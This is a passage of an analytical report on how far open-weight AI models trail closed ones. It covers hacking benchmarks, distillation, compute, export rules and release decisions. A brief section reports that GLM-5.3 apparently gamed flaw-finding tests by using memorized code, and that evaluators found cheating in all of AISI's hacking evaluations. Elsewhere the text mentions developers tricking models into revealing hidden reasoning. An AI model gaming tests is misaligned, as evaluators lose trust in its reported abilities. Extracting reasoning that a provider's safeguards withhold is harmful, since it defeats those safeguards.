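Many short tests also leave little room for a gap to appear. On four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, GLM-5.2 and the closed models all scored above 90%. The same pattern appeared in November 2025, when CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking. It slightly beat GPT-5 on a mathematics contest, 93.1% to 91.8%, but scored 40.0% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

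### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026. CAISI published an assessment of its hacking ability on 17 September (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking and estimated that it was around four months behind leading US systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Tests at Anthropic by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues also found it strong at building exploits.

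Epoch AI's index of hacking ability shows a longer lag for the same model. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported that GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The difference between the estimates matters because of the jump in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared. CAISI's estimate of four months, counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, reaches April and would mean that an open model had roughly caught up with those two. Epoch's six to seven months, counted the same way, reaches January or February, before either had appeared. If Epoch's figure is instead counted back from October, it reaches March or April, and the two estimates nearly agree. They also rest on different sets of tests, which alone could explain a difference of two or three months.

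GLM-5.3 was still well behind the newest closed models. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, although The Straits Times notes that the tests were not identical.

AISI and CAISI do not appear to have tested Kimi K3.1 Pro. Its hacking ability may be further behind than its general ability, because Moonshot removed hacking-related material from its training. On Moonshot's hacking benchmark, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% and a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The precautions thus doubled the failure rate, though K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Its 64-day lag in general ability is a poor guide to how soon open-weight models will match the hacking ability of the best closed models.

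### What the tests leave out

The simulated networks are easier to attack than a well-run company. They have no active defenders or security software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. The designers also ensured that a route through each network exists, and the model starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it access. These conditions make the tests easier for all the models, so their effect on the lag is unclear. Adding defenders might well widen the lag, since a less reliable model would make more mistakes for them to notice.

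Other choices make open models look weaker than they are. AISI did not tune its software or instructions to get the best out of them, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their ability. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals in place, though people with the weights can remove them.

CAISI tested the closed models with their providers' filters switched off, to measure their full abilities. Ordinary customers get the filtered versions, so the difference between what an attacker can get from a closed model and from a downloaded one may be smaller than the difference in ability.

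Some scores may also not measure what the testers intended. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. A model that memorized the original code in training can find a flaw by spotting what has changed. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorized code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, and UK AISI found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the measured lag between open and closed models.

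### Comparing the estimates

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, average for 2026 to date | 4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, three models released since July, each at release | 2 to 6 months |
| Dborin, June 2026 | Average across 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months |
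| SemiAnalysis | Time to catch the closed model that began the era of AI agents | 4.8 months |
| Mozilla, 2026 | Length of task a model completes half the time | 4.4 months |
| Analysis of 17 benchmarks, 2026 | Score thresholds on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| Same analysis | Score thresholds on private tests | 8 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
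| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, short hacking tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
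| 4o4-ai | GLM-5, hacking tasks timed by professionals | 5.7 months |
| CAISI, September 2026, in The Straits Times | GLM-5.3, hacking | About 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, Epoch's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

The best-supported figure is GLM-5.2's four-month lag on hacking. AISI and CAISI both reached it using different sets of tasks, and both found the model's performance comparable to Opus 4.6's.

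The narrowing since 2025 on AISI's hacking tests is probably real, because the same institution measured both periods and the change is large. The longer lags on private tests and long tasks are probably also real. Several testers found them independently, and AISI found a longer lag for one model, although it treats its ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few. It remains uncertain how much of the extra lag on private tests comes from secrecy.

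CAISI's overall estimates of the lag, eight months for V4-Pro and six for GLM-5.2, are weak evidence that open models were catching up. CAISI ran both models on eight of the same benchmarks, and on seven of them their scores differ by about two percentage points or less. GLM-5.2 was clearly ahead only on a hacking test. Yet CAISI matched V4-Pro to GPT-5 and GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2, and those two GPT models came out four months apart, so a small difference in ability can change the estimated lag by months.

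The general estimates between three and five months differ too little, and in too many details of method, for their order to mean much.

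## Whether developers with less computing power can keep up

Most developers of open-weight models have about a tenth of the leading companies' computing power, or compute, but they have stayed within a year of the frontier. This is mainly because matching a known level of ability takes less compute than reaching it first. They can probably keep this up as long as they can copy methods and train on stronger models' answers. Overtaking the leaders looks much harder. By late 2026, American chip rules and defences against copying had begun to slow some of the main developers trailing them.

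The tenfold estimate comes from Anson Ho's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (Epoch AI, 2026). In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI spent even more. These totals cover experiments and serving customers as well as training. For training alone, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10^24 arithmetic operations and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. Tenfold is a rough figure, and the gap between two individual companies can be larger. Since Anthropic spent over ten times as much as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, it spent over twenty times as much as at least one of them.

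### Inventing, copying and distilling

A developer with less compute can try to invent better methods than the leaders have, copy the leaders' methods, or distill, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs. Ho asks whether each approach helps the developer with less compute more than it helps the leaders, because if both gain equally, the gap stays tenfold.

Scarce computing power encourages developers to invent more efficient methods. DeepSeek developed MLA, which cuts the memory a model needs to handle long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses less compute. A small developer can also take risks that a leader might avoid, because a failed training run costs the leader many times more. But developers need compute to test their ideas, and experiments already take up most of AI companies' compute. Some inventions also save more compute at larger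 scale, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice what DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for the cost of living. Ho thinks the leaders are more likely to invent faster, and points out that Google developed the Transformer and OpenAI developed the first reasoning models.

Nathan Lambert, who trains open models at the Allen Institute for AI and writes the newsletter Interconnects, reached a similar view after touring Chinese AI companies. He told Shao, in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs*, that these companies are fast followers. They can see what a successful model looks like and concentrate on building it well and cheaply.

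Followers have a better record at copying. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leading company develops a new kind of model and jumps ahead, then others work out what it did and close the gap.

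Ho doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold difference. A follower that understood a new method the day it was released would still need perhaps three months for a new training run, which is most of the lag that Epoch AI measures on general benchmarks. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them the cost of research. The leaders can also copy the followers, especially when the followers publish their work.

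That last objection seems weak because, although both sides can copy, the side that is behind has more to copy. Lambert has also come to think that Chinese developers get more out of each dollar, although the reasons are unclear. Lambert's *Open models recap*, a podcast from July 2026, includes one suggested reason from a Moonshot engineer, who said it helps that the company is only trying to catch up. Chinese developers also have far fewer customers to serve, which leaves more of their chips free for training.

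Distillation passes Ho's test most clearly, because a company that already has the best model has no stronger one to distill. Ho guesses that distillation narrows the tenfold gap severalfold but doesn't close it.

### From a compute gap to a lag in months

A simple model converts these ratios into time using effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines better software as software that needs less compute to reach the same capability. A company that doubles its compute and halves the amount it needs for a given capability therefore has four times as much effective compute.

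Suppose the frontier's effective compute grows G-fold each year, and a follower always has k times less. The follower now has what the frontier had L years ago, when the frontier had k times less than it has today. So G^L = k, and

L = ln k / ln G.

If leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, G is 12. With k = 10, the lag is then 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If distillation and copying cut k to 2.5, the lag is 4.4 months. That is close to most of the lags measured on general benchmarks, but it only weakly supports the model, because 2.5 is only one possible reading of Ho's "several times".

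The value of G is also uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast methods improve, all roughly three- to fourfold a year, and then questions them. For compute, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported in October 2025 that Josh You of Epoch AI considered fivefold annual growth ambitious. Growth can also stall, as when GPT-5 used less compute for pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training, on huge amounts of text) than the model before it.

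| Compute growth per year | Gain from methods per year | G | Lag if k = 10 | Lag if k = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3× | 6 | 15.4 months | 6.1 months |
| 4× | 3× | 12 | 11.1 months | 4.4 months |
| 5× | 4× | 20 | 9.2 months | 3.7 months |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher rate of improvement in methods, 16 to 60 times a year. It measures something slightly different, which is how fast the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls. It also includes post-training, meaning everything developers do to a model after pretraining. This catch-up rate matters most to a follower. If a follower's compute grows fourfold a year and the compute it needs to match an existing model falls sixteenfold, it makes up a tenfold deficit in 6.6 months. If the compute it needs falls sixtyfold, it takes 5.0 months.

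The measured lags therefore fit two explanations. Methods may improve about threefold a year, with distillation accounting for most of the remaining difference, or catching up may now take little computing power for many reasons, of which distillation is only one. Ending distillation completely could stretch the lag from about four months to as much as eleven under the first explanation, but would matter less under the second.

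The formula also shows that the lag can shrink while the gap in ability stays the same. Suppose G doubles from 12 to 24 while k stays at 2.5. The lag falls from 4.4 months to 3.5 because both developers' effective compute is growing faster, but the leader still has 2.5 times as much, and its models are as far ahead in ability as before.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. A gap of about five points equals four months of progress at the later pace, but nearly eight months at the earlier one. If a lag stayed the same in months while the frontier sped up, the difference in ability would have grown.

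### What distillation transfers

To distill a model, a developer sends it many problems and collects its answers and, where possible, the reasoning and actions behind them. The developer then trains its own model to produce the same text. Leading companies hide much of their models' reasoning, but Lambert says Chinese developers trick Claude and GPT models into revealing it.

DeepSeek trained four of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, and the benefit depended on the size of the model being trained. The scores below, which Ho compiled, are for competition mathematics (AIME), a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond).

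| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 14-billion-parameter model kept most of R1's ability on all three tests. The smallest model did well only on MATH. On the science questions, which have four possible answers each, it scored less than nine percentage points above what guessing would get.

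Ho calculates that distillation reduced the pretraining compute needed for a given score by a factor of several on GPQA Diamond and by a factor of hundreds or more on MATH. This difference suggests that a single benchmark is a poor guide to what a model has learned overall. Broader evidence points to smaller savings. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size while training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it saved at most a factor of six. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini may be several times smaller than GPT-5, and people comparing their answers preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time. However, OpenAI's mini models do noticeably worse on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge.

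A developer doesn't need an enormous amount of data to distill a model. About 4 billion tokens were enough to distill R1, and Ho estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

#### Why followers still need reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to success. Lambert argues that most of the strongest abilities of current models come from this stage, and that training on the outputs of another company's model does little to replace it. Those outputs can give a model a useful start by showing it how a competent agent does a job. After that, the model has to improve on its own attempts, and its developer has to supply the compute, the practice tasks and the software to run them.

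The commentator Ben Thompson has argued the opposite, that distillation matters more as reinforcement learning grows, because a trailing developer can use the strongest models to grade its own model's attempts. Lambert replies that this would be far too slow and expensive, since a large run may involve tens of millions of attempts. But a company training a leading model might well pay for it, since grading 30 million long attempts would cost $30 million if each cost a dollar. Speed is the stronger objection, because the training chips would have to wait for a busy outside service to return each grade.

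Researchers who train models on worked examples have also found that the strongest model isn't always the best teacher. According to Lambert, the best open dataset of this kind still uses answers from QwQ-32B, an old and fairly small reasoning model, and attempts to do better with newer models have mostly failed. Lambert and the podcast's other speaker, Florian Brand, add that anyone can distill Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 without getting past a provider's defences, so if distillation were enough, many more companies would have models that good. Lambert builds open models and opposes restrictions on distillation, but this argument doesn't depend on trusting what Chinese developers say about themselves.

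#### Accusations and denials

By April 2026 Anthropic had accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. In September it reported nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude linked to suspected distillation and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. If the exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would contain nearly 200 billion tokens, about fifty times the number used to distill R1. OpenAI said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot.

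The White House went further in July, alleging that Moonshot had created Kimi K3 using Anthropic's Fable model and restricted Nvidia chips. It also threatened sanctions, according to Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic*. Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Neither Moonshot nor Z.ai answered Reuters' questions in November. By then, an unnamed person familiar with Moonshot had said the company had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use.

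Moonshot could have both improved its architecture and used Claude's outputs, so its answer doesn't settle whether it used them. The dates limit how much Fable 5 can have contributed, because Anthropic released it on 9 June and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July. Five weeks is long enough to collect answers and use them late in training, but pretraining a model of K3's size must have begun well before Fable 5's release. Earlier Claude models could have contributed over a longer period.

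K3 did much worse at building exploits than on general tests, which may be indirect evidence of distillation. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that because Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, a model trained on Claude's answers would see few good examples. But Anthropic has also accused Z.ai of distillation, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is strong at building exploits. Moonshot may have just put less effort into hacking.

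### Filters and withheld models

Leading companies can make distillation harder by banning the accounts that do it, hiding more of their models' reasoning, or withholding their best models. These defences seem to be working to some extent. Z.ai missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One unnamed source told The Business Times that the delay was partly due to better safeguards against distillation, and another said the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot.

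These are anonymous accounts of private projects, and the developers may find other sources of data, as Moonshot reportedly did. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects that the lag will grow from between three and six months to about nine if the crackdown succeeds. With G = 12, nine months corresponds to k = 6.4, so followers would lose much, but not all, of the benefit of distillation.

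Withholding a model is the most reliable defence, because outsiders cannot collect its answers. Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models, and Brand expects developers to restrict more frontier models in this way. This would slow followers down, but the delay might not appear in the usual figures, which measure the lag from the leader's public release.

### The chip rule of November 2026

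The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Chinese developers got around this partly by renting the same chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for data centres outside the United States that supply Chinese companies with advanced computing power above a threshold equivalent to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is far too few to train a leading model. Transformer cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 older chips, each about a third as good as an H100, so GPT-4's cluster would have had about eleven times the computing power of the threshold.

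Some operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will judge requests case by case, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for qualifying American companies.

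Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents its compute and prefers overseas providers. The Business Times reports that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to at least twelve if it loses access to them completely, and that Kimi K4 could be delayed until around the middle of 2027. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 could be delayed until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

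Longer intervals between releases raise the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind at release. If the best open model is always two months behind at release and nothing replaces it for six months, the lag grows from two months to eight and averages five. With twelve months between releases, it averages eight. Other developers' models and smaller updates would fill some of the gaps, as K3.1 Pro did between K3 and K4. But a developer with less compute will probably also be further behind on release day.

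Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that defences against distillation would have an effect sooner than limits on overseas compute, because they hinder the post-training used for intermediate releases. Limits on overseas compute affect the large pretraining runs used for flagship models. Strong updates to existing models in early 2027 would therefore not show that the chip rule had failed.

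To soften the effect, Moonshot is looking for chips to rent in Europe and plans to ask Chinese manufacturers about training on theirs. Smuggling may also continue. In July, Lambert and Brand thought Chinese developers' access to foreign chips had increased substantially over the previous six to nine months, through both smuggling and overseas data centres. If so, K3 and its rivals were developed when compute was unusually easy to get, and Chinese developers' lag behind the frontier in late 2026 may be a poor guide to their lag in 2027.

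Meanwhile, the leading developers are building data centres that will each hold millions of chips. Ho, writing before the new rule, thought the overall compute gap had changed little over time and was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. The rule makes the gap more likely to widen.

### AI research inside the leading companies

The leading companies use their own models to do AI research. If this speeds up their work much more than their followers', k will grow even if the gap in chips doesn't.

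OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, from November 2026, gives the most detailed public record of pretraining progress. It reports log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, on OpenAI code that the models hadn't seen. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to this record. They found that the score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

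OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) similarly argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so when it solved the problem it could apply two years of research and a stock of unused compute at once. That would be a single jump, which followers could later copy. But OpenAI also reports that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its newest models, and says an avalanche of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

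The jump in pretraining also doesn't appear in broader measures of ability. METR noted on 5 December that Epoch AI's general index and another index had stayed on trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how well models use extra output tokens, which perplexity doesn't measure.

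The evidence from Anthropic points more strongly to AI as the cause. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's research and estimated that its models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and credited most of it to AI. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models.

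The lag of open-weight models gives a rough check on whether only the leaders have sped up. Suppose open models were three months behind in October 2025, Epoch AI's long-run average at the time, and that over the next year they kept their old pace while the leader moved 1.9 times as fast as before. The gap would have grown from 0.25 to 1.15 years of progress at the old rate. The leader covers that distance in 7.3 months at its new speed, so open models should now be about 7.3 months behind. But Raschka's lags for models released since July 2026 run from two to six months. Either the followers sped up too, or much of Anthropic's gain is in models it hasn't released, or 1.9 is too high. With 1.4 instead, the predicted lag is 5.6 months, which these figures can't rule out.

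Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). By late November, The News International reported, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was calling AI's help in building newer models a major factor in recent gains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the real research tasks AI can handle are much shorter than benchmark trends imply. This evidence counts more against forecasts of full automation than against METR's estimate, because a model can save researchers a lot of time without being able to finish long projects alone.

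Followers can use AI for research too, including the leaders' public models. But the leaders get the best models first and have more chips to run them on. Anthropic's staff told METR that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Self-reports like these are probably too high, but if even part of the difference between the two models is real, early access to a new model is valuable.

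Secrecy may also make it harder to keep up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI finds many small improvements that the company keeps secret, followers will have less to copy.

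### What could narrow the gap

Chinese developers' most direct response to American export controls is to use Chinese chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on systems built around its Ascend processors. Brand thinks it very likely that Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, trained a recent version of its LongCat model entirely on Chinese chips, as the company claims. Domestic chips are also useful for reinforcement learning, where a model spends much of its time producing attempts at tasks. A developer can run those attempts on weaker chips and save its Nvidia chips for the rest of the work.

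China still can't make enough AI chips. The consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that the country's chip industry struggles to supply enough capacity for training, and called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the computing capacity available in China couldn't replace what the company rents abroad.

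Developers with less computing power may not need as many large pretraining runs to keep up. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Nearly all the progress during that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Z.ai has been improving its models in a similar way, releasing a new version every month or two. It built GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and says that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times that size.

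This lets a developer without a giant cluster keep improving for a while. But reinforcement learning now takes a lot of compute too, and OpenAI's pretraining scores have been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3. A developer that could only do post-training would have to match the leaders' progress in both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

A limit on the benefits of scale would help followers more. There were signs of one in late 2024 and 2025, when headlines declared scaling dead. Transformer reports that GPT-4.5, a very large model, disappointed many people. But OpenAI's results in 2026 make it unlikely that leading companies have reached such a limit. OpenAI expects its perplexity scores to flatten eventually, because no model can predict text perfectly, but it expects each small improvement near that floor to bring a larger gain in intelligence.

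Performance on individual tasks can have a ceiling even if general ability doesn't. Brand says the best open and closed models are already good enough for much everyday programming, but expects leading closed models to keep their advantage in work such as finding new proofs and drugs. A developer that never catches up in general can still build a model good enough for a particular job, including a particular kind of cyberattack.

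## Who will keep publishing weights

The lag also depends on whether developers that can build near-frontier models keep publishing them. So far, when one has stopped, others have continued, and neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly blocked a major release. Promises to keep publishing have been unreliable, because companies have changed their plans when their commercial position changed. A developer that overtook the best closed models would have more reason to stop than any open developer has had yet.

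### What companies gain and lose

Releasing weights for free is an inexpensive way for a little-known company to win users. *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents*, an essay from June 2026, describes such releases as easy marketing wins for Chinese developers. Other companies then build their tools around the model. According to Nolan's *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (2026), Meta gained influence over the industry this way with Llama, although rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

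Publishing probably helps with hiring too. Lily Ottinger of the newsletter ChinaTalk toured Chinese AI companies and met researchers who had learned from open-source software and wanted to give something back. She recalls in the newsletter's *Kimi and Xi* that they described openness as "in our blood".

Some companies profit from open models because they sell the chips or cloud computing that the models run on. Nvidia wants to sell chips to many developers and hosts rather than to a handful of large customers, and Amazon charges for computing whichever model its cloud customers choose. A free model can also force rivals to lower their prices. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that many corporate supporters of open weights want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI.

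The main cost of publishing weights is lost revenue, since any host can sell access to the model and any company can build on it. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base for a proprietary model. But a developer that is short of chips loses less. Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers to Kimi K3, so it could not have served some of the customers who went to other hosts. OpenAI and Anthropic have far more capacity to sell, so they would lose far more revenue by publishing their weights.

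A company can lose money serving customers. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, called Z.ai's commercial footing "completely unsustainable" and expected AI agents to raise its running costs and losses. Publishing weights moves some of those costs to other hosts, along with the income from the customers they serve.

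Several developers have responded by tightening their licences while still publishing weights. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the standard MIT licence and advertised it as having "no regional limits". Z.ai then added an extra condition to the licence for its next flagship model.

| Model | Weights published | Main commercial condition |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | None |
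| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Companies selling model access need an agreement if their group's revenue exceeds $20 million |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | Companies selling model access must pass a Z.ai security review if their group's revenue exceeds $10 billion |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | "Limited commercial terms"; free for many developers |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | A $20 million clause much like Kimi K3's |

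These terms hardly affect someone running a private copy, but the fees they require from large hosts could help a developer afford to keep publishing weights.

### Meta's two reversals

In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". Fortune (2025) recalled the statement when he began to back away from it. Zuckerberg had argued that because AI was so competitive, releasing one model would not give away a large advantage over the next best. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* also quotes his safety argument that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more compute can hold bad actors in check. But he also said on a podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make release unsafe.

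By July 2025, Zuckerberg was promising to open-source only some of Meta's work. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark as a closed model, though Zuckerberg said open models would follow. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) called Muse Spark a clean break from Llama. The change worried developers who had built projects on Llama, according to *Life After Llama*.

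Meta resumed publishing weights in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a single graphics card. It also promised the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market, and released them on 15 October. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, that fits in the memory of two Apple desktop computers. Meta gave it additional safety training because its weights would be public.

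Commercial motives explain this sequence better than safety concerns do. Nolan points out that Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and that open weights gave the company a way to stand out and a political argument for government support. If Meta had kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 because it was too dangerous to publish, it should have been even more reluctant to release the weights of a more advanced version that October. As a safeguard, Meta did give its independent directors power to approve the safety criteria for releases and, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), to review whether each release meets them.

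### Other developers with mixed records

OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some models, such as gpt-oss and Gemma, but keep their strongest ones closed. This lets them compete for developers' attention without undercutting their main products. Such releases do little to narrow the gap between open and closed models at the frontier.

Alibaba published many Qwen models in 2025 but offered its largest, Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. In August 2026 The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* listed the newer Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models, which suggests that Alibaba had become more willing to publish its best models. Mistral kept its first Large model closed in February 2024 but released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026. Amazon, which had kept its earlier Nova models closed, published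 Ergo in December.

In most of these decisions, companies published weights when they were behind and had a reputation to build or something else to sell, and closed a model when they thought it could earn money as a product. Meta is a partial exception, since it was behind in April 2026 and closed Muse Spark anyway. If this pattern holds, open models are more likely to stay a few months behind than to take the lead, because a developer that took the lead would have the most to gain from closing its models. This is untested because no open-weight developer has yet led on general ability.

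### How Z.ai released GLM-5.3

Z.ai provides the most detailed example of a developer weighing misuse against release. On 14 August 2026 it announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks to complete security assessments and strengthen safeguards. The Standard reported that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said this was probably the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release.

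Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was weaker than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0%. GLM-5.2 scored only 24.4% on that test. The two GLM models share a base model, so post-training alone more than doubled the score.

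Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, calls the model's hacking ability emergent and says that it developed "faster than we expected". Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* explains that Z.ai had the model practise hacking tasks in controlled environments, so the ability was not entirely an accident. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggests that Z.ai meant to make the model better at discovering flaws, but its ability to exploit them grew more than the company intended, which would reconcile the two accounts.

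Z.ai planned to give selected security partners access to the model first, in controlled environments, and then widen the group. Only verified users in a "trusted access" programme would be able to use the model's most sensitive hacking functions. Z.ai added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained it to reject malicious tasks. The company also published a ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, and offered to scan other projects for their maintainers.

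GLM-5.3's weights came out on schedule or slightly early. Z.ai announced the release on 28 August, but noze's *GLM-5.3* dates the files on Hugging Face to 25 August, 11 days after the model's launch. Z.ai had published GLM-5.2's weights three days after launch. Moonshot had also taken 11 days to publish Kimi K3's weights, so only the reason for Z.ai's delay was new.

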